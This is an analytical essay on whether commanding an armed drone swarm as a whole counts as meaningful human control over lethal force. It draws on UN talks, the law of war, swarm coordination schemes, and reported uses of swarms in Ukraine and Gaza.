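# Can control of an armed drone swarm as a whole be meaningful human control over lethal force?

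## What does it mean for a person to control an armed swarm?

An armed drone swarm is a group of drones that carry weapons and coordinate towards a shared goal. One person can direct the whole group without flying any of the drones. That person gives the swarm a task, an area, a time limit and a description of what it may attack, and software on the drones assigns search areas and targets to each of them. People disagree about whether setting these terms amounts to control over the individual killings that result.

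Soldiers have an old argument that controlling a swarm as a whole can be meaningful human control over lethal force. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's command philosophy, a leader states the purpose and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. A general who orders a brigade to take a town does not choose who gets shot, but few people would say she has lost control of the brigade. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to robots. They argue that demanding "control" over autonomous machines assumes that the machines have little autonomy and that an operator micromanages them, and they prefer to talk about command.

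The comparison is flawed because the soldiers in a brigade, unlike drones, can understand an order, refuse an unlawful one and stand trial for obeying it. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this, answering "Yes and No" to whether a machine could meet several of the mission-command principles they list. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), a speech the campaign coalition gave at UN talks in March, takes the opposite view, that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

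### What counts as a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes defining swarms as systems of several robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. This definition sets no minimum number, so a swarm could be two units or thousands.

Coordination is the essential part of this definition. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests calling an attack by many drones at once a "proto-swarm" rather than a swarm if the drones do not communicate and coordinate with one another. The distinction matters for control. If fifty drones fly at a base, each with its own pilot or pre-set route, somebody can say who chose each drone's target. In a swarm, the drones may settle on a target by exchanging data, without any person having chosen it.

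UNIDIR judges that direct control of each drone would be counterproductive and most likely impossible, and that human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole as the number of drones grows. For a large swarm, control through goals, tactics and limits ("swarm-level control") is therefore more or less the only kind available.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, one operator has twelve armed drones. She draws a 2 km by 3 km box on a map, sets a forty-minute limit and orders them to attack armoured vehicles.

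The drones spread out over the six square kilometres and search. Each compares its sensor data with a target profile, a set of detectable features that defines what the weapon may attack. Here the profile might consist of the outline of a turret, a pair of tracks and a hot engine. When something matches, the drones exchange data, the software assigns one or two of them to it, and they strike. An engagement is the use of force against one target, by however many drones. If each drone can strike only once, there can be up to twelve engagements, spread over the forty minutes or all within a single minute.

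At launch the operator knew the purpose, the place, the duration and the kind of target, but not which vehicles the drones would find, how many, when, or who would be standing next to them. In this case she is also the commander, who decides whether the swarm will fly and on what terms. In a real unit the operator and the commander may be different people, and the operator may have had no say in the target profile.

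Most definitions of an autonomous weapon system would cover her swarm. The best known is the US Department of Defense's, which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* traces to a 2012 directive. The 2023 version, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the weapon selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. These definitions do not require artificial intelligence, and some autonomous weapons do not use it, as Anews' news explainer *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

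An operator who tells a swarm to "attack armoured vehicles" leaves the selection of targets to the drones, at least under the interpretation given in September 2026 by the chair of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty through which states discuss these weapons in Geneva. According to the UN transcript, he said that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class, and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the system still counts as autonomous. The answer might well be different if the operator had spotted five particular tanks on reconnaissance footage and sent the swarm after those five. The chair's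 interpretation is a sensible place to draw the line, but it should not carry too much weight, because he gave it orally and the UN does not treat the automatic transcript as an official record.

### In, on and off the loop

Writers often classify these weapons by the human's place in a "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until somebody approves. With a human on the loop, it can strike without approval, but somebody watches and can stop it. With a human off the loop (or out of it), nobody approves or supervises the strike.

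These labels suit a single weapon and a single decision. The operator with the twelve drones is in the loop for the mission, because no drone flies until she orders it. For any one engagement she is on the loop at best, and only if she can see what is happening and can intervene. For a drone that has dropped behind a hill and lost its radio link, she is off the loop. All three labels can apply to her within five minutes, so a seller can advertise whichever one suggests the most human control.

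The labels also describe a person's place in the decision process without covering how well she understands the situation. Verbruggen warns that operators who take the final decision to strike may still lose track of the situation, or may accept a machine's recommendation without really assessing it. If the swarm in the example did ask for approval of every engagement, and sent eight requests in one minute, the operator would be in the loop by any standard definition but would have an average of seven and a half seconds for each vehicle.

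### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Dissatisfaction with button-pressing is where the phrase "meaningful human control" gets its force. Article 36, a British advocacy organisation, called for such control "over individual attacks". Its managing partner Richard Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff then tried to give the idea some content for delegates to a CCW meeting in April 2016. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, derive the requirement from two premises:

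- Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
- A person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts her, without clarity or awareness of what she is doing, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

Almost nobody in the debate rejects either premise. Together they rule out a swarm that roams without direction and one whose human approver clicks through prompts she cannot evaluate, but they do not settle the case of the box and the forty minutes. Suppose the operator in that case had a clear head when she chose the place, the time and the kind of target. She then did much more than press a button, but unlike the person at the button, she never dealt with any particular vehicle.

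Roff and Moyes did not expect the premises to settle such cases. They treat "meaningful" as little more than a sign that governments still have to work out which form of control is necessary, and they say openly that the choice of threshold will be political. They argue that control over any technology is stronger when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent; when the user has accurate information about the outcome she seeks, the technology and the context; when people act in time and can intervene in time; and when they are accountable to some standard.

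Roff and Moyes are firmer about where control has to apply. In the law of war an "attack" is an act of violence against the adversary, and planners and commanders have legal duties for each one. Roff and Moyes conclude that people must exercise legal judgement over each attack at the tactical level, and that an autonomous weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. A general's orders higher up are no substitute. But they admit that one attack can include several applications of force against several objects, and that nobody has fixed how close together in space or time these must be. The forty-minute mission might therefore be one attack, which the operator judged when she launched it, or as many as twelve, none of which she judged individually. Roff and Moyes worry that armed forces will stretch the word "attack" to cover whatever the technology can do,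 while knowing less and less about each strike. Commanders are less able to predict the outcome when the area is wider, the period longer or the environment more complicated.

Verbruggen found that even supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" did not agree on what people should control or how much control is enough, and reported that Russia regarded the concept as politicising and the United States as divisive. The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) uses different wording in its drafts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 version, which has "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the group had reversed the order, and the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) has "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

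The change from "meaningful" to "context-appropriate" matters because "meaningful" suggests a minimum, however vague, below which control does not count. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances, so a swarm over open sea could need less of it than a swarm over a town. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether there is a minimum. Campaigners have noticed the change. The meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September 2026 with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

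The group finished its report a few days later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but criticises the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in the last round of bargaining. The July draft had still required all four, as ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, shows. The cut is striking because Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing put predictability, reliability and something close to explainability first, on the grounds that a user without them cannot know what she is controlling. In den Bosch described the result more generously, telling delegates in the transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*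 that the report's risk-mitigation measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. In November 2026 states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, left its legal nature open.

### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already applies to swarms, whatever the outcome of those talks. Three of its duties matter most here.

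Distinction requires the parties to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage she anticipates. Precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, check that the target is what they believe it to be, choose means that limit the harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions assigns these precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes take those words to mean human beings, the only ones the law addresses.

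In the hypothetical box, a tank in an open field raises few difficulties. An armoured ambulance has the outline and engine heat of a target, but the law protects it. A tank against the wall of an inhabited apartment block is a lawful target, but striking it may still be unlawful, depending on who is in the building and how important the tank is at the time. A target profile based on turrets, tracks and heat contains no information about the people inside or the tank's importance.

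### Four questions about the same operator

The question of whether an operator "has control" covers several abilities, and she can have some without the others. A gunner cannot call back a shell, but he has a fair idea of where it will land. An operator with a perfect off switch may have no idea when she should use it.

Prediction concerns what she could know at launch. She would need to know the range of things the twelve drones might do in that terrain, including how they behave as a group, but nobody expects her to name the vehicle and the minute. Swarms can show emergent behaviour, which arises from the drones' interactions with each other and their surroundings and is not programmed into any single drone. Verbruggen notes that engineers cannot verify a swarm's behaviour from the programming of its individual drones, so twelve drones that each passed their tests may still behave unexpectedly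 as a group.

Somebody or something also has to judge targets, which includes telling an ambulance from a troop carrier and noticing when the crew of a burning tank has climbed out with hands raised. The operator may have made all her judgements when she picked the box, based on intelligence that the area held enemy armour and no civilians. That could be good enough in an empty desert, but it looks much weaker in a suburb, where the people present can change within forty minutes.

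Suppose families on tractors drive into the box in the twenty-fifth minute. Her control now depends on whether she can stop the swarm. She has to see the tractors, recognize that they are a reason to stop, and get an order through to every drone before the next strike, possibly despite jamming. Roff and Moyes accept that "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the weapon and the harm at stake, and that another system or process might intervene where humans are too slow.

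Suppose a drone hits the ambulance and kills the people in it. The operator gave a lawful order, an engineer wrote a recognition system that mostly works, and an official approved it after trials. If nobody intended the deaths and nobody was plainly careless, the result may be a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly answer. Armed forces could close the gap by decree, making the operator accountable for everything the swarm does. Verbruggen sees an ethical dilemma in this, because the operator would be blamed for a system that is hard to control. Blaming her would be fair only if she had a real chance to foresee the strike, judge the target or call the drones back.

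## What does the operator decide, and what do the drones decide?

A person can choose which vehicle a swarm attacks while the swarm's software chooses which drone attacks it. *Swarm Robotics*, a study for UNIDIR (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), describes a swarm in which a human operator picks the target and authorises the group to attack it. The drones then work out which of them should go, based on factors such as distance and payload. This kind of autonomy raises few worries about human control, because the operator has chosen the target whichever drone hits it.

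The hypothetical operator with twelve drones and a six-square-kilometre box has left both questions to the drones. A drone "decides" in the sense that its software calculates a score and acts on it, under rules that engineers wrote, possibly years earlier. The choice to hit a particular vehicle may therefore come from the operator, the designer or the drones' calculations on the spot, and it usually comes from a mixture of these.

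### From the order to the impact

A drone can follow the order "attack armoured vehicles" only if somebody has already defined those words. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the harmless example of a swarm that has to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them. A programmer must first specify what counts as a "red thing" and a "protective boundary".

For a weapon, the definition is the target profile. Moyes (2019) points out in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* that every system that finds and strikes targets by itself must have one, and that operators also rely on it to understand what their weapon can do. The operator in the example may have written the profile herself, picked it from a menu or never seen it.

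After launch, the drones search the box, and if the software divides it evenly, each drone gets half a square kilometre. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026) simulated eight rescue drones that bid for squares on an eight-by-eight grid, with the bids weighted by distance. In a scheme like this, the operator draws the boundary of the search area but does not know which part of it any given drone will be over ten minutes in.

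Detection happens when a sensor picks up something that stands out from the background, such as a warm shape on a cold field. A typical classifier then scores how well the shape fits the profile, and anything above some threshold counts as an armoured vehicle. A lower threshold catches more tanks but also more tractors, so whoever set it has already chosen a balance between missing targets and wrongly targeting other vehicles. Even a perfect match is only indirect evidence, because profiles typically rely on proxy indicators of the intended target (Article 36, 2019). In the example, the proxies include tracks and a hot engine, and a tracked excavator at work has both.

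Allocation matches drones to vehicles, and the drones then attack. A designer may have added a final check before the attack, such as a second classification at close range or a request for the operator's approval. In the example, the drones don't request approval, so everything after launch happens without the operator. Article 36 describes the result as force applied at a specific time and place that no human commander has set, which leaves a "window of uncertainty" about the effects.

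### Two drones and two vehicles

Allocation sounds like the least troubling of these steps, since it seems to affect only the division of labour among the drones. But it can also change which vehicle gets hit. Suppose that two of the drones, A and B, carry one warhead each, and that two vehicles have matched the profile. The distances are:

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 200 m | 900 m |
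| Drone B | 400 m | 600 m |

The designer's rule minimises the total distance flown. Sending A to vehicle 1 and B to vehicle 2 takes 200 + 600 = 800 metres. The other way round takes 900 + 400 = 1,300 metres. So A heads for vehicle 1 and B for vehicle 2, and if all goes well they hit both.

A few seconds later, enemy fire brings down A. B has barely moved, and it has one warhead for two vehicles. It had been about to strike vehicle 2, which is 600 metres away, but the same rule now sends it to vehicle 1, which is 400 metres away. B hits vehicle 1, and vehicle 2 drives off.

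Nobody made a new decision. The operator's order is the same as before, and she may not know that A is gone. The designer wrote a rule about distances without knowing that either vehicle existed. Yet if vehicle 1 was parked against a farmhouse and vehicle 2 stood in an open field, the only strike was the one beside the farmhouse. If the designer had instead ranked targets by military value, and vehicle 2 was a tank while vehicle 1 was a troop carrier, B would have stayed on course for the tank.

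Civilian researchers present this kind of reshuffling as an advantage. Giacomossi and colleagues report that their simulated swarm kept a 93% mission success rate with a quarter of the drones out of action, because the others took over their tasks. This is good in a rescue, where it doesn't matter which drone searches which area.

The number of reassignments depends on the allocation rule. *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026) compares five rules in simulation. The paper's own rule, which matches the drones' abilities to each region's needs, led to about 4 reassignments. A greedy rule led to 7, a rule based on battery charge to 9, one based on distance to 11 and random assignment to 15. These figures come from simulated unarmed drones, so they can't be used to predict the numbers for an armed swarm. But a designer who picks an allocation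 rule for armed drones also influences how often a strike will move from one drone to another.

### Four ways to organise a swarm

The calculation with A and B could take place on one drone, on several or on none in particular. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, lists four arrangements, from most to least centralised: central control, hierarchy, consensus and emergent coordination. Verbruggen uses the same four, but notes that many roboticists would not call a centrally controlled group a swarm.

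Under **central control**, one planner collects data from all the drones and gives each of them a task. If the operator gives the planner a list of five particular vehicles, she has chosen the targets, and the planner only assigns drones to attack them. If she specifies only a class of vehicle, the planner's software picks the targets, using whatever ranking its designer gave it. Central control therefore doesn't by itself mean that a person chooses the targets, but it puts the choice in one place, where a person could more easily inspect or overrule it.

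The planner is usually one of the drones, and which drone it is may change. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that if the enemy destroys the planner, control can pass to another drone with the necessary equipment, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest.

The comparison between swarms and soldiers under mission command also works badly when control is central. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* argues that having a central system direct every drone one step at a time runs counter to US Air Force doctrine, because nobody can give such a group a mission-type order. Its drones have no room to interpret orders. The analogy with a general and her brigade works better when control is looser, but the operator then has less say over each drone.

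In a **hierarchy**, the operator commands several squad leaders, which pass instructions down to their squads. The twelve drones might form three squads of four, and the operator could tell the squad nearest a village to search without attacking. This gives her finer control than one order for the whole box. But within an attacking squad, the leader's software still selects which vehicles to attack unless she has named them. Relaying instructions also takes longer as the group grows, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the arrangement works best for small groups.

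In coordination by **consensus**, the drones exchange votes or bids until they converge on an answer, and no drone is in charge. A bid is a number that might combine distance, fuel and payload. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced what became a standard consensus method. As *CC-OPI* (2026) describes it, each drone builds a bundle of tasks according to how much each task would add to its score, and predefined rules resolve the conflict when two drones claim the same task.

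If there are enough warheads for every matching vehicle, the auction only determines which drone hits which vehicle. If there are fifteen vehicles and twelve drones, it also determines which three vehicles are left alone. The drones' bids determine this under a formula the designer chose, and the operator's order doesn't affect it. The method also needs the drones to stay in contact, and *CC-OPI* reports that solution quality drops substantially when communication falls below a certain level. In an armed swarm, for instance, two groups of drones that had lost contact might both attack the same vehicle.

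**Emergent coordination** needs no messages between the drones. Each drone reacts to its neighbours and surroundings, as starlings do in a flock. A designer might write the rule "attack the nearest match unless another drone is already diving at it". Whether a given vehicle is hit then depends on which drones were nearby and what each could see of the others. The operator sets only the search area, the time limit and the target profile, and the drones' interactions determine who is attacked within those limits.

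Real designs can mix these arrangements. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a design for search and rescue, combines a hierarchy of groups with an auction that has no central arbiter. It also distinguishes the operator's tasks from those the swarm discovers, and gives priority to the operator's. That distinction would be worth making in armed swarms too, where a "self-generated" task could be to attack a vehicle that no person selected. Giving priority to the operator's targets would not stop the drones from attacking that vehicle afterwards.

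Scharre thinks the best swarm would switch between arrangements, using bandwidth when it's available and decentralising when it isn't. If so, jamming partway through a mission could change who chooses the targets.

No arrangement is best at everything. In Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's comparison, central control is more predictable because the human gives more specific commands, which pass through only one intermediary, but losing its controller can cripple the swarm. Looser arrangements survive losses better but are harder to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that resilience and speed may matter most when a swarm has to overwhelm air defences, while predictability may matter more than speed in an attack on soft targets. This is sensible advice, but a commander can follow it only if her swarm offers more than one arrangement.

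A designer can also add human approval to any of the four. Scharre proposes dividing the work among several people, so that one monitors the health of the drones, another sets goals and a third approves high-risk actions such as the use of force. This would return the choice of target to a person, at least formally.

### Four ways to steer a swarm

Verbruggen's 2019 study and Barca's *A review of human swarm interaction* (2026) both describe four main ways an operator can influence a swarm. The operator can choose a pre-programmed tactic, change the software's parameters, direct a leader drone or alter the signals that the drones respond to.

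Verbruggen expects the most common tool on the battlefield to be the playbook, a set of predefined tactics from which the operator chooses. The operator decides which play to run and when. The designer has already decided what each play consists of, including the conditions under which a drone goes from tracking a vehicle to striking it. Under an order like "search and attack", the drones choose the particular victims.

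Verbruggen's claim that playbooks reflect the intention of the designers, "not operators", is too strong, because an operator who picks "observe" instead of "attack" has made a decision on which lives depend. It is more accurate to say that a play reflects the intentions of both, and that the operator can only express an intention that some designer anticipated.

Verbruggen's comparison of two American air-defence systems suggests that the split between what commanders decide and what designers decide can vary. Commanders using the naval system Aegis write a specific doctrine for each mission, with limits on how the system may act. Operators of the land-based Patriot have much less freedom, because they choose between pre-programmed modes on a display. She cites an argument that Aegis captures the intent of the mission commander, while Patriot captures that of its designers and testers. A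 playbook that commanders could rewrite before each mission would be closer to Aegis. It would still have gaps, because, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out, pre-programmed behaviour copes poorly with situations that nobody planned for.

Parameters are numbers in the swarm's algorithms, such as the spacing between drones or the "personality" settings that affect how they vote. Barca calls changing them the most indirect way of guiding a swarm, because they affect the group only through the drones' interactions with one another and their surroundings. Verbruggen says that, for this reason, engineers mostly set them during development. The classification threshold could be an exception. An operator who raised it from 0.8 to 0.95 would change which vehicles the drones attack without having looked at any of those vehicles.

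The box and the time limit are parameters in a looser sense. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that when the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 microdrones, a flight plan was requested for each drone. The drones worked out their own paths in flight, so planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box". Air forces already use boxes when they send fighter pilots to search an assigned area for targets that other aircraft will strike. But a human pilot can look at what he has found before anyone attacks it.

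Directing a leader drone gives the operator the most direct hold on a particular target. She can fly the leader up to one vehicle, look at it through the camera and attack. What happens next depends on the designer:

- If the followers only keep formation, she has chosen one target and the swarm attacks nothing else.
- If they attack whatever the leader attacks, she has chosen the target for the whole group.
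- If they treat the leader's strike as a signal to attack everything nearby that matches the profile, she has chosen one vehicle and the drones choose the rest.

Barca warns that steering a swarm through a leader also raises the operator's workload and that an adversary can target the leaders. Verbruggen notes that piloting a leader remotely requires a connection with very little delay.

The operator can also place virtual signals in the drones' picture of their surroundings. Researchers have used simulated pheromones, beacons and predators. Scharre imagines using such signals to draw drones towards targets and keep them away from threats. An operator could mark a particular tank this way, but the drones would weigh the mark against everything else they respond to, so she would change the odds of an attack without ordering one. If she marks a whole street, the drones and their profile determine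 what they attack there.

Virtual signals can control very large swarms, but they are hard to use well. Barca cites a simulation in which operators used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 drones. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues had people steer a foraging swarm either by selecting robots directly or by placing beacons, and untrained operators did better with direct selection. With armed drones, a badly placed beacon could draw an attack to the wrong street. Barca adds that most research on steering swarms takes place in simulation or with a small number of robots, so these tools may not work as smoothly in a war.

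### When several drones judge the same vehicle

So far, a single drone has classified the vehicle. If several drones classify the same vehicle differently, the swarm needs a composition rule to turn their classifications into one decision to attack or hold off. Giacomossi and colleagues' rescue drones, for example, use a consensus procedure to verify what they have found.

Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes three such rules, which he sees reflected in the war in Ukraine. Under the first, a small group attacks only when every drone's own targeting threshold is met. Under the second, an operation counts as a success if enough drones reach their targets, even if many are lost. Under the third, a lead drone coordinates and the others follow, so anyone who deceives the leader deceives them all. Oktenli stresses that engineers and commanders choose the rule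 long before the swarm flies, and that their choice also determines where in the process a human makes a decision, if anywhere.

A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on the choice. It is not Oktenli's, and its numbers are invented. His "enough of the group" rule is about how many drones reach their targets, so a vote in which three out of five must agree only approximates it.

Suppose five drones look at a civilian vehicle, and each has a 5% chance of misreading it as a target, independently of the others. The chance that all five misread it is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The last column below gives the results for a real target, assuming that each drone recognises it 90% of the time.

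| Rule | Chance of attacking the civilian vehicle | Chance of attacking a real target |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.00003% | 59% |
| At least three must agree | 0.12% | 99% |
| One leader decides | 5% | 90% |
| Any one drone suffices | 23% | 99.999% |

The drones, cameras and recognition software are the same in every row. If twenty civilian vehicles cross the box and each of five drones examines every vehicle once, the leader rule leads to one wrongful attack per mission on average, and the any-one rule leads to four or five. The three-drone rule leads to about one wrongful attack in every forty such missions.

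The any-one rule is not on Oktenli's list, but a swarm follows it by default if each drone may act on its own reading without checking with the others. In this example, requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful attacks but lets four in ten real targets go, which a commander under pressure might well consider too many. The three-drone vote produces fewer wrongful attacks and misses fewer real targets than the single leader, but the figures hold only if the drones err independently, and drones with the same software may well make the same mistake at the same time.

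Voting also takes drones away from other work. The twelve drones in the box start out spread over six square kilometres, and bringing five to look at one vehicle leaves seven for the rest of the area. So a designer could reasonably settle for having only two drones vote.

Losing drones can also change the risk of hitting a civilian vehicle. Suppose the designer wrote the three-drone rule as "a majority of the drones present", and the enemy shoots down two of the five. Two of the remaining three can now order an attack, and the chance of hitting the civilian vehicle rises from 0.12% to about 0.7%. If the designer had instead written "three drones, whatever happens", the same losses would have lowered the chance to about 0.01%, but the swarm would have missed more real targets. The two rules work identically while all five drones are flying, and an operator who has only read "majority vote"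 in the manual cannot tell which one she has.

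## Which swarms have fought, and who chose their targets?

In the combat swarms that sources describe in most detail, a person picks the targets. Some drones have reportedly picked their own targets in combat, but most of these reports contain little evidence that the drones coordinated. Russia's V2U attack drone is the only weapon reported to have both picked its own targets and coordinated with other drones in combat.

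Nearly all the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and from interested parties. Manufacturers want to sell their software, Ukrainian officials examine the wreckage of Russian drones, and Russia's defence ministry praises its own weapons. Outsiders have checked few of their claims, though the claims may still be true.

Human operators choose the targets for most attack drones in Ukraine. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, machine vision is used on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, when a drone locks onto a target that its operator has already chosen. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, describes in Salon a Ukrainian drone that lost contact with its operator in November 2025 and still struck what was probably a Russian tank. The operator had selected the tank, and the software only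 steered the drone into it.

### Large attacks that were probably not swarms

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched roughly 100 small drones at Russian airbases spread over several time zones, after smuggling them close to their targets in wooden containers. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, so the drones did not coordinate themselves as a swarm would. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls the operation a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy. If the reports are right, somebody can say what each drone was supposed to hit, so an attack can involve many drones and still be under direct human control.

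Commentators also call Russian mass drone attacks "swarms". Tyler Jackson, a US Air Force officer writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, calls this misleading because the attacks consisted of many one-way drones hitting single targets without communicating with one another. He wrote when Russia was still setting up drone factories with Iran's help, so his assessment may be out of date.

*Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes an article in the Russian defence ministry's journal *Military Thought*. The article claims that in February 2026 swarms of 20 to 30 Geran-2 long-range drones overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300–400%, with algorithms dividing the drones into scouts, decoys and strikers. These swarms would be much larger than any other in this section, but nobody outside the Russian government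 appears to have confirmed the claim, and it's unclear what the percentages measure. The division of roles also doesn't show who chose the targets. A planner could have entered the coordinates of every power station before launch and left the software to decide which drones would act as decoys.

It is also unclear whether Ukraine's mass attacks used swarms. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow stretch of the front. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from *The Economist*, suggests that swarms "may have played a role", but the only sign of this is the large number of drones.

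### Gaza, 2021

In 2021, the Israel Defense Forces used drones in Gaza to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. The Straits Times calls these drones the first combat drone swarm, but says it is unclear how they communicated with one another. It is therefore also uncertain how they coordinated and whether they were a swarm at all. The article doesn't give the number of drones.

It is also unclear what the drones did after finding a rocket crew. "Track down" could mean that they attacked the crew or passed its position to people who attacked it with something else. In the second case, a person could have chosen every target, and the software would have decided only where to look. This may have been the first combat swarm, but the episode can't show how much control an operator has over a swarm's targets.

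### Drones that wait for the operator

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes a drone system called Pasika. The drones plan their own route to an area set in advance, circle there and stay in touch by radio. They strike only when ordered to attack targets that the operator has identified.

This resembles the hypothetical operator's box, except that reaching the box doesn't authorize the drones to attack what is in it. The software plans the flight, but a person chooses what to hit. The coordination that The Straits Times describes also takes place while the drones fly and wait. Pasika may therefore work as a swarm only until the attack begins, when the operator starts using the drones individually, one target at a time.

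A Ukrainian National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told the newspaper that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. That is plausible, since drones already circling overhead don't have to be launched and flown to the front. But this is one user's testimony, without dates or numbers of drones, and it doesn't show how carefully an operator can identify targets during such an assault.

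Swarmer's software gives the drones more to do. A typical group consists of three drones, one scout and two bombers. The Straits Times dates the first reported success to September 2025. The fullest description is in *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. The work is divided as follows:

- The operator sets the zone in which the drones search for enemy positions. A planner and a navigator complete the crew.
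- The scout sends back video, and the operator orders strikes on targets marked in it.
- The bombers work out between them which attacks first and when, based on distance to the target, remaining battery power and available bombs.
- They continue until their software recognises that the target has been destroyed. The operator can abort the mission.

A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the system more than 100 times said, "You set the target and they do the rest." The drones' part is mostly choosing which of them attacks, a kind of autonomy that raises few worries about human control.

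The operator chooses which position to bomb, but a recognition program controls when the bombing stops. Each bomber can carry up to 25 small bombs, so a pair could drop up to 50 on one position. If the program fails to recognise a collapsed dugout as destroyed, the bombers might return to it while medics are pulling out the wounded. The operator could call them off, but she can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, so her order could presumably come too late to stop the next bomb.

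There's also some doubt about who marks the targets in the video, because the description fits two possibilities. If the operator finds a dugout and marks it, she has chosen it in the ordinary sense. If software marks it and she approves, she still makes the last decision but depends much more on the software's judgement.

Swarmer's system is the best-attested coordinated system in combat, with more than 100 uses by the officer's count. But the details of how its drones coordinate come from its maker and its users, and nobody has published an independent study of what it hit. The American company Auterion offers comparable software that automatically reassigns a lost drone's target to another drone. The Straits Times reports only that this software may already be in use in Ukraine.

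### The V2U's coloured wings

Russia's V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, says the V2U can search for and select targets with on-board artificial intelligence, as Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports. Its computer uses a Jetson Orin, a small module made by the American company Nvidia. The HUR says Russia uses the drone mainly in Ukraine's north-eastern Sumy region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*.

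The drone's target profile apparently consists of images. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, it searches as far as 60 km behind the front for matches to stored images of the most valuable Ukrainian equipment, such as tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. If so, people choose the class of target when they load the images, and the software then selects which vehicle to attack.

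Russia has reportedly flown V2U drones in groups of two to about six. The evidence that they coordinate comes largely from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who reports on Russian drones. Long War Journal notes that his accounts of V2U strikes suggest the drones have some ability to work together, but that HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, did not address whether they do.

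The drones appear to coordinate by sight. According to The Straits Times, each V2U has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. A red drone might attack the highest-priority target and an orange one the second. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over the red one's target. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can divide targets in a similar way, with the first missile in a salvo attacking the highest-priority target and the second attacking the next.

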